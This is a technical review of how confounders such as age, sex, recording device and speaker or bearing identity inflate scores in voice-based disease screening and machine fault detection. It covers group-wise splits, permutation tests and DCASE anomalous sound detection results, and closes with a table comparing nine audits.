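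Patients and volunteers often differ in age and sex because of the disease. Parkinson's disease is about 1.5 times as common in men as in women, and COPD becomes more common with age. Recruitment can add to the difference. In a Quebec collection that Akhaddar and colleagues used, 64% of the people with Parkinson's were men, compared with 33% of the controls. Labelling every man in that collection a patient would give a ROC-AUC of 0.65. The researchers selected a balanced subset to avoid this problem.

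The mPower study had a similar problem with age. Thousands of people with and without Parkinson's joined it through an iPhone app and recorded themselves saying "aaah". Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues (2017), in *On the analysis of personalized medication response*, found that the controls were much younger than the patients. To compare people of similar ages, they had to limit their voice analysis to 277 patients and 96 controls aged 61 to 86.

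### Separating COPD from age

In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti reanalysed a Swedish collection of 1,246 recordings of a sustained "ah", which 30 people with COPD and 38 controls recorded on their own smartphones. The team that collected the recordings had reported a ROC-AUC of 0.82 for a model that used age and gender as well as voice.

That team reported matching the groups to within five years, with mean ages of 72.0 for patients and 72.1 for controls. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti counted each person once, the means were 72.7 for patients and about 65 for controls. The original averages probably counted recordings instead of people. One 80-year-old control supplied 306 recordings, a quarter of the collection, which made the controls look older. Kafentzis and Arvaniti excluded this person, leaving 67 people, and found that eight of the other 37 controls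 had no patient within five years of their age.

Ranking these 67 people by age gives a ROC-AUC of 0.68. The patients were all between 56 and 81, while the controls ranged from 28 to 88, so ranking people by how close their age is to 78 gives a higher AUC, 0.72. A flexible model could learn a rule like that.

To remove this advantage, the researchers paired each patient with a control who was not already paired and was no more than two years older or younger. They trained their models on people of all ages, tested them only on people left out of training, and then recalculated the scores on the matched pairs alone. They repeated the pairing 2,000 times and got about 24 pairs each time.

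| Information given to the model | ROC-AUC, all 67 people | ROC-AUC, age-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.709 | 0.531 |
| Age and gender | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Voice (49 features) | 0.696 | 0.717 |
| Voice without duration | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| Voice and gender | 0.702 | 0.682 |
| Voice, gender and age | 0.712 | 0.626 |

In the full group, the scores of the age model and the voice model were statistically indistinguishable. On the matched pairs, the age model fell almost to chance while the voice model kept its score. Kafentzis and Arvaniti also checked the matching by ranking the matched people by age, which gave 0.510, and by gender, which gave 0.479. Gender was already balanced before matching, since 47% of the patients and 49% of the controls were men.

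The voice therefore seems to contain some information related to COPD beyond age and gender, but the evidence is weak. With only 24 pairs, the 95% interval for the score of 0.717 is 0.552 to 0.859. A second tree-based algorithm also scored 0.717, but a linear model scored 0.583, which was not clearly above chance.

Models given age as an input lost more of their score on the age-matched pairs than models without it. Kafentzis and Arvaniti conclude that such a model learns less about the voice because age is easier to use. But age also still affects the model's scores after matching, when it no longer helps separate patients from controls, and that alone would make the ranking worse. Whichever explanation is right, models trained without age did better on people of similar ages.

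The length of the "ah" could be a sign of disease or a result of the instructions. Patients held it for 15.3 seconds on average and controls for 16.7. A shorter time could indicate reduced lung capacity if participants had to continue for as long as they could, but the difference would have nothing to do with their lungs if they had to stop after a fixed time. The researchers could not tell which applied, so they tested the voice model without duration. Its score fell from 0.717 to 0.681, a small change given the width of the intervals, and the second tree-based algorithm scored slightly higher without it.

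The researchers could not exclude recording conditions as an explanation for their results, which they call the study's most substantive limitation. Participants used their own phones, and the released dataset contains calculated features, not audio, so outsiders cannot run the non-speech test on it or look for traces of particular phones.

### Recognising people instead of disease

In studies with many recordings per person, a group-wise split by person is called a *subject-wise split*. A *record-wise split* assigns recordings to the training and test sets at random, so most people appear in both. The resulting data leakage is called *identity confounding*.

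Record-wise splits were once common. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis and found record-wise splits in 28 of them.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for how much of a score comes from recognising people. It works as follows:

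1. Divide the recordings into training and test sets, and keep this division fixed.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label.
3. Train a new model on the training recordings with the shuffled labels.
4. Calculate its ROC-AUC on the test recordings, using the shuffled labels as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.
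6. Compare the score from the real diagnoses with the scores from the shuffled ones.

Shuffling the labels removes the link between voice and disease but not the link between voice and speaker. Suppose Anna has Parkinson's and the shuffle labels her healthy. Under a record-wise split, her recordings appear in both the training and test sets, all labelled "healthy", so a model that recognises her voice gets the answer right. If the scores on shuffled labels centre well above 0.5, the model can recognise speakers.

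The comparison in step 6 tests whether the model has also learned something about the disease. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one. If 30 of 1,000 do, p is 0.03.

The researchers applied the test to mPower recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 age-matched male controls, each with at least 100 recordings. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), a longer, earlier account, gives the detailed results. With a record-wise split, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.952. When the diagnoses were shuffled, the median was 0.954 (p = 0.58), so the model did just as well with meaningless labels. With a subject-wise split, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5, and the model again did no better with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones (p = 0.72).

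These results explain the 0.952, but they do not rule out signs of Parkinson's in the voices. Recognising people already gives a score of 0.954, which leaves little room for a sign of disease to raise it. The subject-wise test avoids this ceiling, but 22 people are too few to reveal a weak effect. The team also used recordings from 240 men, with at least ten from each. Individuals were harder to recognise, as expected with more people, but models with a subject-wise split still did not detect the disease from voice. In the same study, the speed and rhythm of tapping on the phone's screen did reveal it.

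A simulation gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers knew whether the disease had an effect. When it had none, the ROC-AUC was 0.80 with a record-wise split and 0.57 with a subject-wise split, which is close to the chance level of 0.5. When they added a strong effect, the subject-wise score was 0.95, only slightly lower than the record-wise score of 0.97.

A model may recognise a person by their surroundings or equipment rather than their body. Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues point out that in mPower's walking test, the length of the room could identify someone, because a short room forces more turns. In the voice test, the phone could identify them, since phones leave traces that a network can recognise. The same problem arises with individual machine parts, such as bearings, and with other medical signals. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*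 (2026) describes a model trained only to recognise people from their brain's electrical activity. Looking up the diagnosis of each person the model named was enough to separate people with depression from controls perfectly.

### Can a subject-wise split be too strict?

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Little and colleagues (2017) defended record-wise splits in some circumstances. People with Parkinson's vary widely, and a small training set may contain nobody like the person in the test set. A model could then fail under a subject-wise split because it had seen too few kinds of patient. On this view, a large gap between the record-wise and subject-wise scores might mean that the subject-wise score is too low.

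The permutation test can help settle this for a particular dataset. A classifier that reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.954 on shuffled diagnoses must be recognizing people, because too little variety in the training data could not produce that score. Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that a shortage of people may also have lowered their subject-wise scores, and they recommend recruiting more. The subject-wise score is still the relevant one for a screening test, which will be used on people whose diagnosis nobody knows.

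Neither the permutation test nor a subject-wise split removes the effect of age. If the patients are older, shuffling the diagnoses breaks the link with age as well as with disease. A model that only estimated age could then beat the shuffled scores and appear to detect Parkinson's. The team therefore matched the men by age before running the test.

### Performance across sexes, ages and languages

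Overall scores can hide large differences between groups. Akhaddar and colleagues trained models on 690 mPower recordings, half from women and half from people with Parkinson's. The model with the best overall accuracy had an F1 score of 0.83 for women and 0.54 for men, where guessing would give about 0.5. For 452 age-matched recordings from people aged 50 to 70, the scores were 0.61 for women and 0.52 for men.

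Most of the women's advantage therefore disappeared. If the female patients in the larger set were older than the female controls, as patients were in mPower overall, age could explain much of the fall. The matched set was also a third smaller, so the model had less training data. Other studies have mixed results on which sex is easier to classify. Of five that Akhaddar and colleagues list, three found better results for women and two for men.

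They also trained models on one sex and tested them on both, and concluded that the models did not generalize to the other sex. The models performed too poorly to test this. On the matched mPower recordings, the network trained on men scored 0.46 on other men and 0.49 on women, so it had learned nothing that could generalize.

A classifier's error rates can also differ between the sexes at the chosen threshold. Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded 89 older Koreans with mild cognitive impairment up to three times each, a year apart, for *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*. Their best model for detecting depression used 12 features of the two lowest vocal-tract resonances. Its specificity was 0.911 for men but 0.616 for women. Women accounted for 43 of the 48 false alarms, but about two-thirds of the recordings without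 depression, so equal false-alarm rates would have given them about 32. Women's resonances are usually higher than men's, and the model applied the same rule to both sexes. The researchers suggest adjusting the features separately for each sex.

Correcting an imbalance in age or sex requires enough patients and controls in each group, which existing collections may lack. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 229 people from the Pitt corpus of dementia speech. Their models separated patients from controls less well among women (0.769) and people aged 65 or under (0.746) than among men and older people. The researchers could balance the sexes but not the ages, because 75% of the patients were over 65, compared with 40% of the controls. Classifying people only by whether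 they were over 65 would give a ROC-AUC of 0.67.

Models also lose accuracy in new languages, though language may not be the main reason. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) trained Parkinson's classifiers on Spanish, German or Czech speech. When they tested each classifier on the other two languages, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 16.3 percentage points. But it also fell by 12.5 points between two Spanish collections with different speakers, one recorded in clean conditions and the other in noisy ones.

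A model's measured performance can also depend on the questionnaire that supplies the labels. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (2026) reports that a depression model, applied to pregnant women without retraining, had a ROC-AUC of 0.645 against one questionnaire and 0.510 against another, for the same women and recordings. The second questionnaire also counts physical symptoms, which pregnancy can cause.

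### Does adjusting for age discard signs of disease?

Many diseases change the voice in ways that resemble ageing. COPD weakens the breath, as age does. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* (2025), a systematic review, notes that normal changes in nerves and muscles could resemble features of depressed speech. If researchers remove every age-related feature of the voice, they may also remove signs of the disease.

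Whether this happens depends on how they adjust. Matching a 72-year-old patient with a 72-year-old control does not alter either recording, so if COPD has made the patient's voice breathier than it would otherwise be, the difference remains. Unlike the symptoms matched in the British COVID-19 study, age is not an effect of the disease, so matching on it does not hide part of what the disease does to the voice. Age matching does lose data, however. In the Swedish study, a typical draw left about 19 of the 67 people unmatched, mostly younger controls, so the matched score is weak evidence about screening younger adults.

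Subtracting the effect of age from the measurements is riskier. Suppose a disease raises a measure of roughness by 10 units and ageing does not affect it. A study has equal numbers of patients and controls, with the patients spread evenly from age 65 to 75 and the controls from 55 to 65. A straight line fitted to everyone rises by 0.75 units a year, because the older people are the ill ones. Subtracting that line removes 7.5 of the 10 units that the disease added. Fitting the line to healthy people alone would avoid the error, but the study would need healthy people as old as its patients.

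This may have affected one of Kopar and colleagues' results. They tested whether their Parkinson's classifiers could distinguish 18 people with Parkinson's from 36 with dementia. Age, sex and education alone separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 to 0.75. When the researchers adjusted the classifiers' scores for those factors, the ROC-AUC was 0.50 to 0.55. The dementia patients were about four years older on average, so the adjustment could have removed some real difference between the diseases. But the classifiers had also failed to distinguish the two conditions before the adjustment.

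Training a network to discard information about age carries a similar risk, but the benefit can outweigh the loss. Saeed and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% this way in the age-skewed version of their COVID-19 experiment.

Whether to adjust for a factor is harder to decide when the disease might cause it. Jeon and colleagues found that speech timing was related to depression after they adjusted for age and sex (p = 0.004), but less clearly once they also adjusted for scores on a short test of memory and thinking (p = 0.066). Cognitive decline may slow speech and produce pauses by itself, in which case the second adjustment was right. But depression can also slow thinking, and then the adjustment would remove part of depression's effect on speech.

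A screening decision can use the patient's age, which a clinic can ask for at no cost, because an older smoker is more likely to have COPD. A voice recording is worth collecting only if it improves on what the clinic already knows. In the full Swedish group, adding the voice features to age and gender changed the ROC-AUC by −0.005, with an interval from −0.153 to 0.140, so the study was too small to tell whether the recording would help.

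## Do machine fault detectors recognise the fault or the machine?

A machine fault detector can score well by recognising individual parts whose condition it has already learned, just as a voice classifier can by recognising speakers whose diagnoses it has learned. The clearest evidence concerns bearings, the rings of balls or rollers that let a shaft turn. On one widely used dataset, a network diagnosed damage almost perfectly in bearings it had trained on, but its ROC-AUC was only about 0.64 on other bearings.

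That result comes from vibration, which a sensor measures on the machine itself. Fewer studies have separated the fault from the machine in airborne sound, which a microphone records from nearby. In one common airborne task, recognising the machine even helps a detector find the fault.

### Vibration and airborne sound

A vibration sensor (accelerometer) sits on the machine's housing, as close as possible to the part it monitors. In *Airborne Sound Analysis for the Detection of Bearing Faults in Railway Vehicles*, Kreuzer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) compared an accelerometer with a microphone on a moving train. The motor's rotation produced sharp lines across the whole frequency range of the vibration signal, but only a few faint ones, all below 5 kHz, in the microphone signal. The microphone also picked up the track, the brakes and other nearby parts.

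Microphones are cheaper than vibration sensors and easier to fit to existing machines, and one microphone can cover several components. But their recordings contain more sound unrelated to the fault, so a score on vibration data is weak evidence of how well a microphone would work. Leakage is a risk with both types of data.

### One bearing on both sides of the split

Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, describe the standard benchmark, a set of vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Researchers there used electric sparks to erode small pits in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of a bearing. They put each damaged bearing at one end of a motor and a healthy one at the other, then recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. Without the largest pits, which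 many studies leave out, the dataset has 18 damaged bearings, one for each combination of damage type, pit size and end of the motor, and only two healthy ones.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of dividing such data. A *segment-wise* split cuts each recording into short pieces and divides them between the training and test sets. A *condition-wise* split keeps each recording whole and divides the recordings by load or speed, for example by training on the lighter loads and testing on the heaviest. The same bearings still appear in both sets, even though the motor runs differently in the test. A *bearing-wise* split is a group-wise split with bearings as the groups.

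The bearing-wise split matches a factory where maintenance staff replace bearings, so the detector has to work on bearings it was not trained on. In the CWRU data, each damaged bearing has only one type of damage, so a model that recognises the bearing can identify the damage.

### A simulation with 48 bearings

To show how far this can raise a score, Vieira and colleagues simulated 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings, with 40 samples from each bearing and 51 features in each sample. Three features averaged 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. The other 48 each belonged to one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. Every feature also had random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

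On a bearing that a model has never seen, only the three fault features are useful. The best possible rule averages them and calls the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging three features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√3, so the threshold lies 0.75√3 ≈ 1.30 standard deviations from each group's mean. With normally distributed noise, the rule is therefore correct 90.30% of the time. In general, with N fault features that differ by A between healthy and faulty bearings, the highest possible accuracy is Φ(A√N/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

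The researchers trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree. Logistic regression can give every feature its own weight, so it can memorise many bearings. The decision tree was limited to three successive yes/no splits, so it had little capacity to do this. When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression exceeded the 90.30% ceiling. It could do so because an identity feature is so much larger than the noise that it reveals the bearing, and hence the label, almost every time.

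On new bearings the order reversed, and the decision tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings. A developer who used the leaked test would have chosen the worse classifier. Training on more bearings improved the scores on new bearings and made the scores on familiar ones less inflated.

### Changing only the test set

Scores on real vibration data also fall when researchers stop testing on the same bearings they trained on. Rosa and colleagues report that a team led by Hendriks got 95% accuracy on CWRU when it split the data by load, and 53% when it split them by pit size, which puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. But the second split also left six damaged bearings to train on instead of 18, so some of the drop could come from this lack of variety.

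Vieira and colleagues ruled out that explanation by training each model once and changing only the test set. In the CWRU experiment, they trained a network on three recordings, one for each type of damage, all with the same pit size and load. They then tested it on the held-out final fifth of those recordings, on recordings of the same three bearings at other loads, and on recordings of bearings with other pit sizes. They repeated this for all 12 combinations of pit size and load.

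Similar experiments used collections from Paderborn and Ottawa. The table gives the ROC-AUC, averaged over the types of damage. Each range covers three forms of input: the raw waveform, its frequency spectrum, and its envelope spectrum, which measures how regularly the vibration rises and falls.

| Vibration data | Held-out parts of the training recordings | Training bearings in another state | Unseen bearings |
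|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 1.000 | 0.998–1.000 (other loads) | 0.632–0.643 |
| Paderborn | 0.986–1.000 | 0.869–0.923 (other speeds or loads) | 0.543–0.770 |
| Ottawa | 0.999–1.000 | 0.902–0.942 (worse damage) | 0.873–0.902 |

Each comparison uses the same trained model, so a lack of training variety cannot explain why it does better on bearings it was trained on. The condition-wise test does almost nothing to remove this advantage on CWRU, where a network trained on one bearing of each type recognised those bearings at all other loads.

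Some of the gap on CWRU may be due to pit size rather than the change of bearing, because all the unseen bearings had pits of a different size from those used in training. One of the 12 models also performed unevenly on unseen bearings, with a ROC-AUC of 0.948 for inner-ring damage, 0.787 for ball damage and 0.539 for outer-ring damage. The features with the most weight in that model were similar in every recording of a training bearing but inconsistent in other bearings with the same damage, which supports the researchers' view that it had learned the individual bearings.

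Leakage mattered much less in the Ottawa data. It includes recordings of each bearing when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising a bearing did not show whether it was faulty. The leaked test set also contained some unseen bearings, which would have reduced the gap.

### How common is the mistake?

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested bearing classifiers on a single collection. They picked ten at random from a search of one engineering journal and added eight from elsewhere. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None reported splitting by bearing. The 17 that explained their split all reported results of at least 97%, and five reported 100%.

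The eight added papers were not a random sample, so the survey cannot give an exact rate for the field. But Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews that had similar findings. One found that 40 of 41 studies using CWRU had a design open to this bias, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

A few studies do report high scores on unseen bearings. The original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict bearing-wise split. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result, although they say the paper describes its split clearly. Their best model for the Paderborn data had a ROC-AUC of 0.796.

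### What detectors can do on new bearings

Models can still score well on a bearing-wise split. When Vieira and colleagues tuned their models properly and tested them on 100 different splits, the best Ottawa network had a ROC-AUC of 0.931. At thresholds that caught 90% of each type of damage, it raised false alarms on 7–9% of the other recordings for the inner ring, outer ring and balls, and on 46% for the cage, which holds the balls apart. These models had learned something about faults that carried over to new bearings.

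Training on more bearings raised scores on unseen bearings in all four collections studied, even though the total number of training samples stayed roughly constant. Recording the same few bearings for longer would not add this variety.

Choosing features based on the physics of the fault can also help. A damaged ring produces an impact each time a ball passes over the pit, at a rate that depends on the bearing's dimensions and speed. On CWRU, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used these impact rates scored 0.851 on unseen bearings, compared with 0.745 for the best neural network. This difference would not have shown up in condition-wise tests, because networks already score close to 1 on them.

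The right split also depends on what will change when the detector is in use. In many factories, operators know where each sensor is but not which bearing is next to it. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors in that case. Since neighbouring sensors can pick up the same bearing, holding out groups of neighbouring sensors is safer, as is holding out entire machines if the detector will have to work on new ones. None of these splits removes a recording confounder, such as electrical interference that occurs only in the faulty recordings.

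### Training on normal sounds only

Real faults are rare and varied, so a factory may have hours of sound from a healthy pump and none from a broken one. *Anomalous sound detection* deals with this by training a detector only on normal sounds. The detector gives each new recording an anomaly score, which should be higher for recordings less like normal operation, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

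*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple detector based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and is trained to rebuild it. The input is five consecutive spectrogram frames of 128 frequency bands each, or 640 numbers. After training on normal recordings, the network should rebuild normal sound well and unfamiliar sound badly. The anomaly score is the network's average squared error in rebuilding the input.

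A detector trained without faulty recordings cannot learn to associate a particular microphone or room with a fault. But it may give a high anomaly score to any unfamiliar sound, including one from a machine that has just started up next door.

The main public test of these systems is part of DCASE, a yearly series of competitions whose name stands for Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events. All its machine-monitoring tasks use airborne sound. The organisers have made them more realistic over time:

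| Year | What the organisers added |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Training on normal sounds only |
| 2021–2022 | Changes in operating conditions or background noise; from 2022, one threshold for both the old and the new conditions |
| 2023–2024 | Final tests on types of machine that teams had not used while developing their systems |
| 2025 | Extra recordings of either the machine without noise or the noise alone |
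| 2026 | A second microphone, farther from the machine, that picks up relatively more noise |

For each new type of machine in 2026, teams received 990 normal clips from the original conditions and ten from the changed ones. The final test had 200 unlabelled clips per machine. The official score is a harmonic mean of the ROC-AUCs for the original and changed conditions and a partial ROC-AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values.

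### The 2026 results

DCASE's published results for 2026 put a team from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories first with 70.2 out of 100. The next team scored 65.5 and the organisers' autoencoder 59.8. Nearly half of the teams scored below the autoencoder. These are the ROC-AUCs for the five machines in the final test:

| Machine | Autoencoder | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 0.565 | 0.718 |
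| Toothbrush | 0.616 | 0.684 |
| Sewing machine | 0.631 | 0.715 |
| Sander | 0.532 | 0.695 |
| Blower and dust collector | 0.778 | 0.886 |

In 2026, the winner led the autoencoder by about ten points. In 2025, DCASE reported 61.6 for the winner and 56.5 for the best baseline, a lead of about five points. The machines and microphones both changed between the two years, so the larger lead does not measure how much the methods improved. The 2026 winner still ranked a faulty sander below a healthy one in about 30% of comparisons.

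A detector in a factory also needs a threshold, which the official score doesn't account for. Several teams' systems labelled every clip in the 2026 test as faulty. Saengthong and Shinozaki (2026), in *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection*, explain that if background noise rises, a healthy machine's score can cross a threshold that worked on the training data, causing false alarms and frequent retuning for operators.

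### When a healthy machine seems more abnormal than a broken one

Changed conditions can strongly affect the autoencoder's scores. In *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*, Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2025) report its ROC-AUCs separately for the original and changed conditions, each comparing healthy recordings from one set of conditions with faulty recordings from both. For a fan, the ROC-AUC was 0.710 with healthy recordings from the original conditions and 0.388 with those from the changed conditions.

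A ROC-AUC of 0.388 means a healthy fan in changed conditions got a higher anomaly score than a faulty fan in about 61% of comparisons. The same happened with a toy car in 2026, where the ROC-AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.379. In both cases, the change in conditions raised the score more than the fault did.

These results do not show which change was responsible. The organisers define changed conditions to include differences in speed, load, temperature, microphone arrangement and background noise. A fan sounds different at a new speed, so a detector that gives it a high score is mistaking an unfamiliar but healthy sound for a fault, not responding to the room or microphone.

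### When recognising the machine helps

Identity is a shortcut with bearings because it predicts the label, but it does not predict the label in the DCASE tasks. The organisers score each machine separately, comparing its normal recordings with its own anomalous ones, so a system that recognised only the machine would score 0.5.

A detector still has to compare each recording with the right machine's normal sound, because a rattle that is normal for one pump could indicate a fault in another. The usual test labels each recording with the machine it came from. In *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026) removed these labels and merged the test recordings from all the machines in a collection, between 7 and 21 machines at a time.

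Without the machine's name, a system can compare a recording with every machine's normal sounds and keep the lowest anomaly score:

s(x) = min over m of sₘ(x)

Without the machine's name, the system compares a recording with the normal sounds of each machine and keeps the lowest anomaly score. Suppose a faulty pump scores 0.9 against normal pump sounds but 0.3 against normal fan sounds. The system keeps the 0.3, in effect treating the faulty pump as a healthy fan, and may miss the fault. Withholding the name would make no difference if the system always selected the right machine.

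The researchers tested several kinds of system on DCASE collections from 2020 to 2025. Each performance figure below is the average of ROC-AUC and its low-false-alarm version. The share lost is the fraction of a system's advantage over guessing that disappeared when it no longer had the machine's identity. In the last column, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition.

| System | Machine known | Machine unknown | Share lost | Recognition of the machine |
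|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to tell machines apart, scores adjusted | 0.703 | 0.697 | 3% | 0.89 |
| BEATs, scores adjusted | 0.673 | 0.654 | 11% | 0.81 |
| BEATs, scores not adjusted | 0.645 | 0.638 | 5% | 0.91 |
| Autoencoder for each machine | 0.567 | 0.554 | 20% | 0.86 |

Systems trained to tell machines apart lost the least. Wilkinghoff and colleagues suggest that this training also teaches a network to ignore background noise that does not help identify a machine. A network that cannot tell two machines apart is unlikely to detect a subtle change in one of them.

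Systems that recognised machines better did not always detect faults better. The adjustment in the table corrects a score for how closely the normal recordings around it resemble one another. It made BEATs worse at recognising machines but better at finding faults. The adjusted system detected faults better without the machine's name than the unadjusted one did with it. The autoencoder's 20% loss amounted to only 0.013, because its advantage over guessing was so small.

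These experiments assumed a fixed set of known machines and only one machine in each recording. A microphone on a factory floor would often pick up several at once.

### Could the detector be recognising the microphone?

A network that learns to tell machines apart can use anything that differs between their recordings. *MIMII Dataset* (2019) describes one of the collections behind the DCASE tasks and notes that each machine was recorded in a separate session. *ToyADMOS* (2019) describes another, with three toy conveyors of different sizes. One microphone was on the conveyor, so its position differed between conveyors. Some of a network's success at recognising these machines could therefore come from the session or the microphone's position.

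That would not directly raise the network's score for detecting faults, because the scores compare recordings of the same machine. But if someone moved the microphone, the network might no longer match a healthy machine with its own normal recordings. The 2026 task does not test this, because the organisers kept the same microphone setup for all recordings of each machine type.

The MIMII dataset mixes machine sounds with background noise recorded separately in real factories. *MIMII DUE* (2021), a later collection, describes choosing a random noise clip for each machine clip and scaling it to a set signal-to-noise ratio. Random mixing makes it unlikely that the noise will reveal which machines are faulty, but noise in a real factory is not randomly assigned, so it could reveal them. For one fan and one pump in MIMII DUE, the noise in the changed conditions came from different factories,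 which tests whether a detector still works at a new site.

There is little direct evidence that an airborne-sound detector has relied on background noise or microphone placement instead of the fault. Most experiments with noise compare how well different methods perform in it. *On-site Noise Exposure technique for noise-robust machine fault classification* (2023) compared five methods on toy cars and trains, and adding noise from the site during training worked best for the cars. But the training and test noise came from the same place, so a method could do well without working at a new site.

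*Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) comes closer to the experiment needed. It tests the same trained systems, with the same normal reference recordings, on one set of test recordings with other machines' sounds or white noise added at seven levels. Because the target machine's sound stays the same, any change in its anomaly score must come from the added sound. With other machines' sounds added, both versions of the paper's method beat an existing one at every level. A similar experiment could play one recording of a healthy machine, capture it with microphones in several positions, and check whether the score changes.

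### Damaged bearings on a moving train

Kreuzer and colleagues tested airborne sound outside the laboratory and checked whether their classifier had learned the axle instead of the fault. They fitted damaged bearings to one car of a commuter train, Car A, and used another, Car B, as a healthy reference. Microphones hung about 30 cm from the motors and gearboxes of two axles on each car. The train made two trips of about four hours each. Both cars travelled over the same track at the same time, so the classifier could not use speed or weather to tell damaged bearings from healthy ones.

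The researchers cut the sound into 0.08-second frames and summarised each with 13 numbers that describe the shape of its spectrum. They labelled the motor recordings from Car A damaged and those from Car B healthy. When they split the frames randomly into training and test sets, a small network labelled about 99% correctly. Frames from the same axle could appear in both sets, so the network could have been recognising the individual axles rather than the damage.

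For a stricter test, they trained the network on the first axle of both cars and tested it on the second axle of both, then did the reverse. Accuracy was still above 92% in each direction. They concluded that the features were related to the fault rather than the axle.

The test makes it unlikely that the network had only memorised one axle, but it could still have learned to recognise the car rather than the fault. In both training and testing, every damaged motor bearing was in Car A and every healthy one was in Car B. Any lasting difference between the cars, such as the sound of their brakes or the response of their microphones, would have predicted the label on the new axle too.

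A second comparison, of gearboxes, partly addresses this. Only one gearbox had a damaged bearing, and the healthy examples included the other gearbox in Car A, so recognising the car was not enough. The network was right 99.75% of the time. But Kreuzer and colleagues again split the frames at random, and all the damaged examples came from one microphone, which the network could have recognised. The same axle also had a damaged motor bearing, and they could not exclude its effect on the gearbox recordings.

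The study included only two damaged motor bearings, and the researchers had introduced the damage artificially. Moving those bearings to Car B, putting healthy ones in Car A, and testing the network again without retraining it would show whether its output depends on the fault or the car.

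## Which audits caught these failures, and what does each one miss?

Testing on a new axle could not show whether Kreuzer and colleagues' network had learned to recognise the car. The audits in the other cases can also detect only some kinds of confounder.

### Nine audits compared

The table gives one case for each audit. A fail means the result points to a confounder or leakage, and a pass means it does not.

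| Audit | Data it needs | Confounders it can find | A case | What a pass proves | What a fail proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-wise split | An identifier for each person, machine or part | Identity | Vibration detectors scored about 0.64 on unseen CWRU bearings | The score does not come from recognising individuals in the training data | Recognising individuals raised the earlier score, unless the new split also left less varied training data |
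| Matched test set | Measured confounders, and enough similar cases and controls | The matched factors | Coppock and colleagues' score for speech fell to 0.619 | The matched factors do not explain the remaining score | The matched factors, or something linked to them, supplied part of the score |
| Non-speech test | Recordings with pauses | Noise, compression and other traces in the pauses, including ones nobody wrote down | Liu and colleagues' network reached 98.9% on silence from the Pitt corpus | This classifier found nothing useful in the pauses, though the speech may still be confounded | The pauses predict the label, though a model trained on whole recordings may not use them |
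| Confounder-only baseline | Labels and measured confounders, but no audio | Any factor on record | Age alone scored 0.709 for COPD | That factor alone predicts little | The factor could produce a score of that size if a model can hear it |
| Prediction of device or site | Features, with device or site labels | Devices and sites that leave a trace in the sound | Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site from silence, with an F1 score of up to 0.89 | This classifier could not recover the device or site from these features | A model could use the device or site |
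| Regression of scores on site prevalence | A model's scores from several sites with different disease rates | Any cue that differs between sites | Zhang and colleagues found a slope of 1.20 across countries | Average scores do not follow the local disease rate | Scores differ between sites even among people with the same disease status |
| Paired recordings | The same sound recorded under two conditions | The condition that changed | Zhang and colleagues' Zambian models generally did worse on unfamiliar devices | The model tolerates that change | That condition affects the score |
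| External validation | New people, recorded independently | Whatever differs between the two collections | The best tuberculosis model fell to 0.615 in Peru | The model works on those people, by whatever cue | Its performance does not carry over |
| Explanation methods | A trained model and example recordings | Mainly brief sounds that someone can name | Bolaños and colleagues clearly identified three of four learned shortcuts | Very little | There is a suspect to test |

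The non-speech test, the confounder-only baseline and predicting the device or site show what a model could learn from the data. To find out what a finished model does, researchers need an audit that examines its scores, such as a matched test set or paired recordings.

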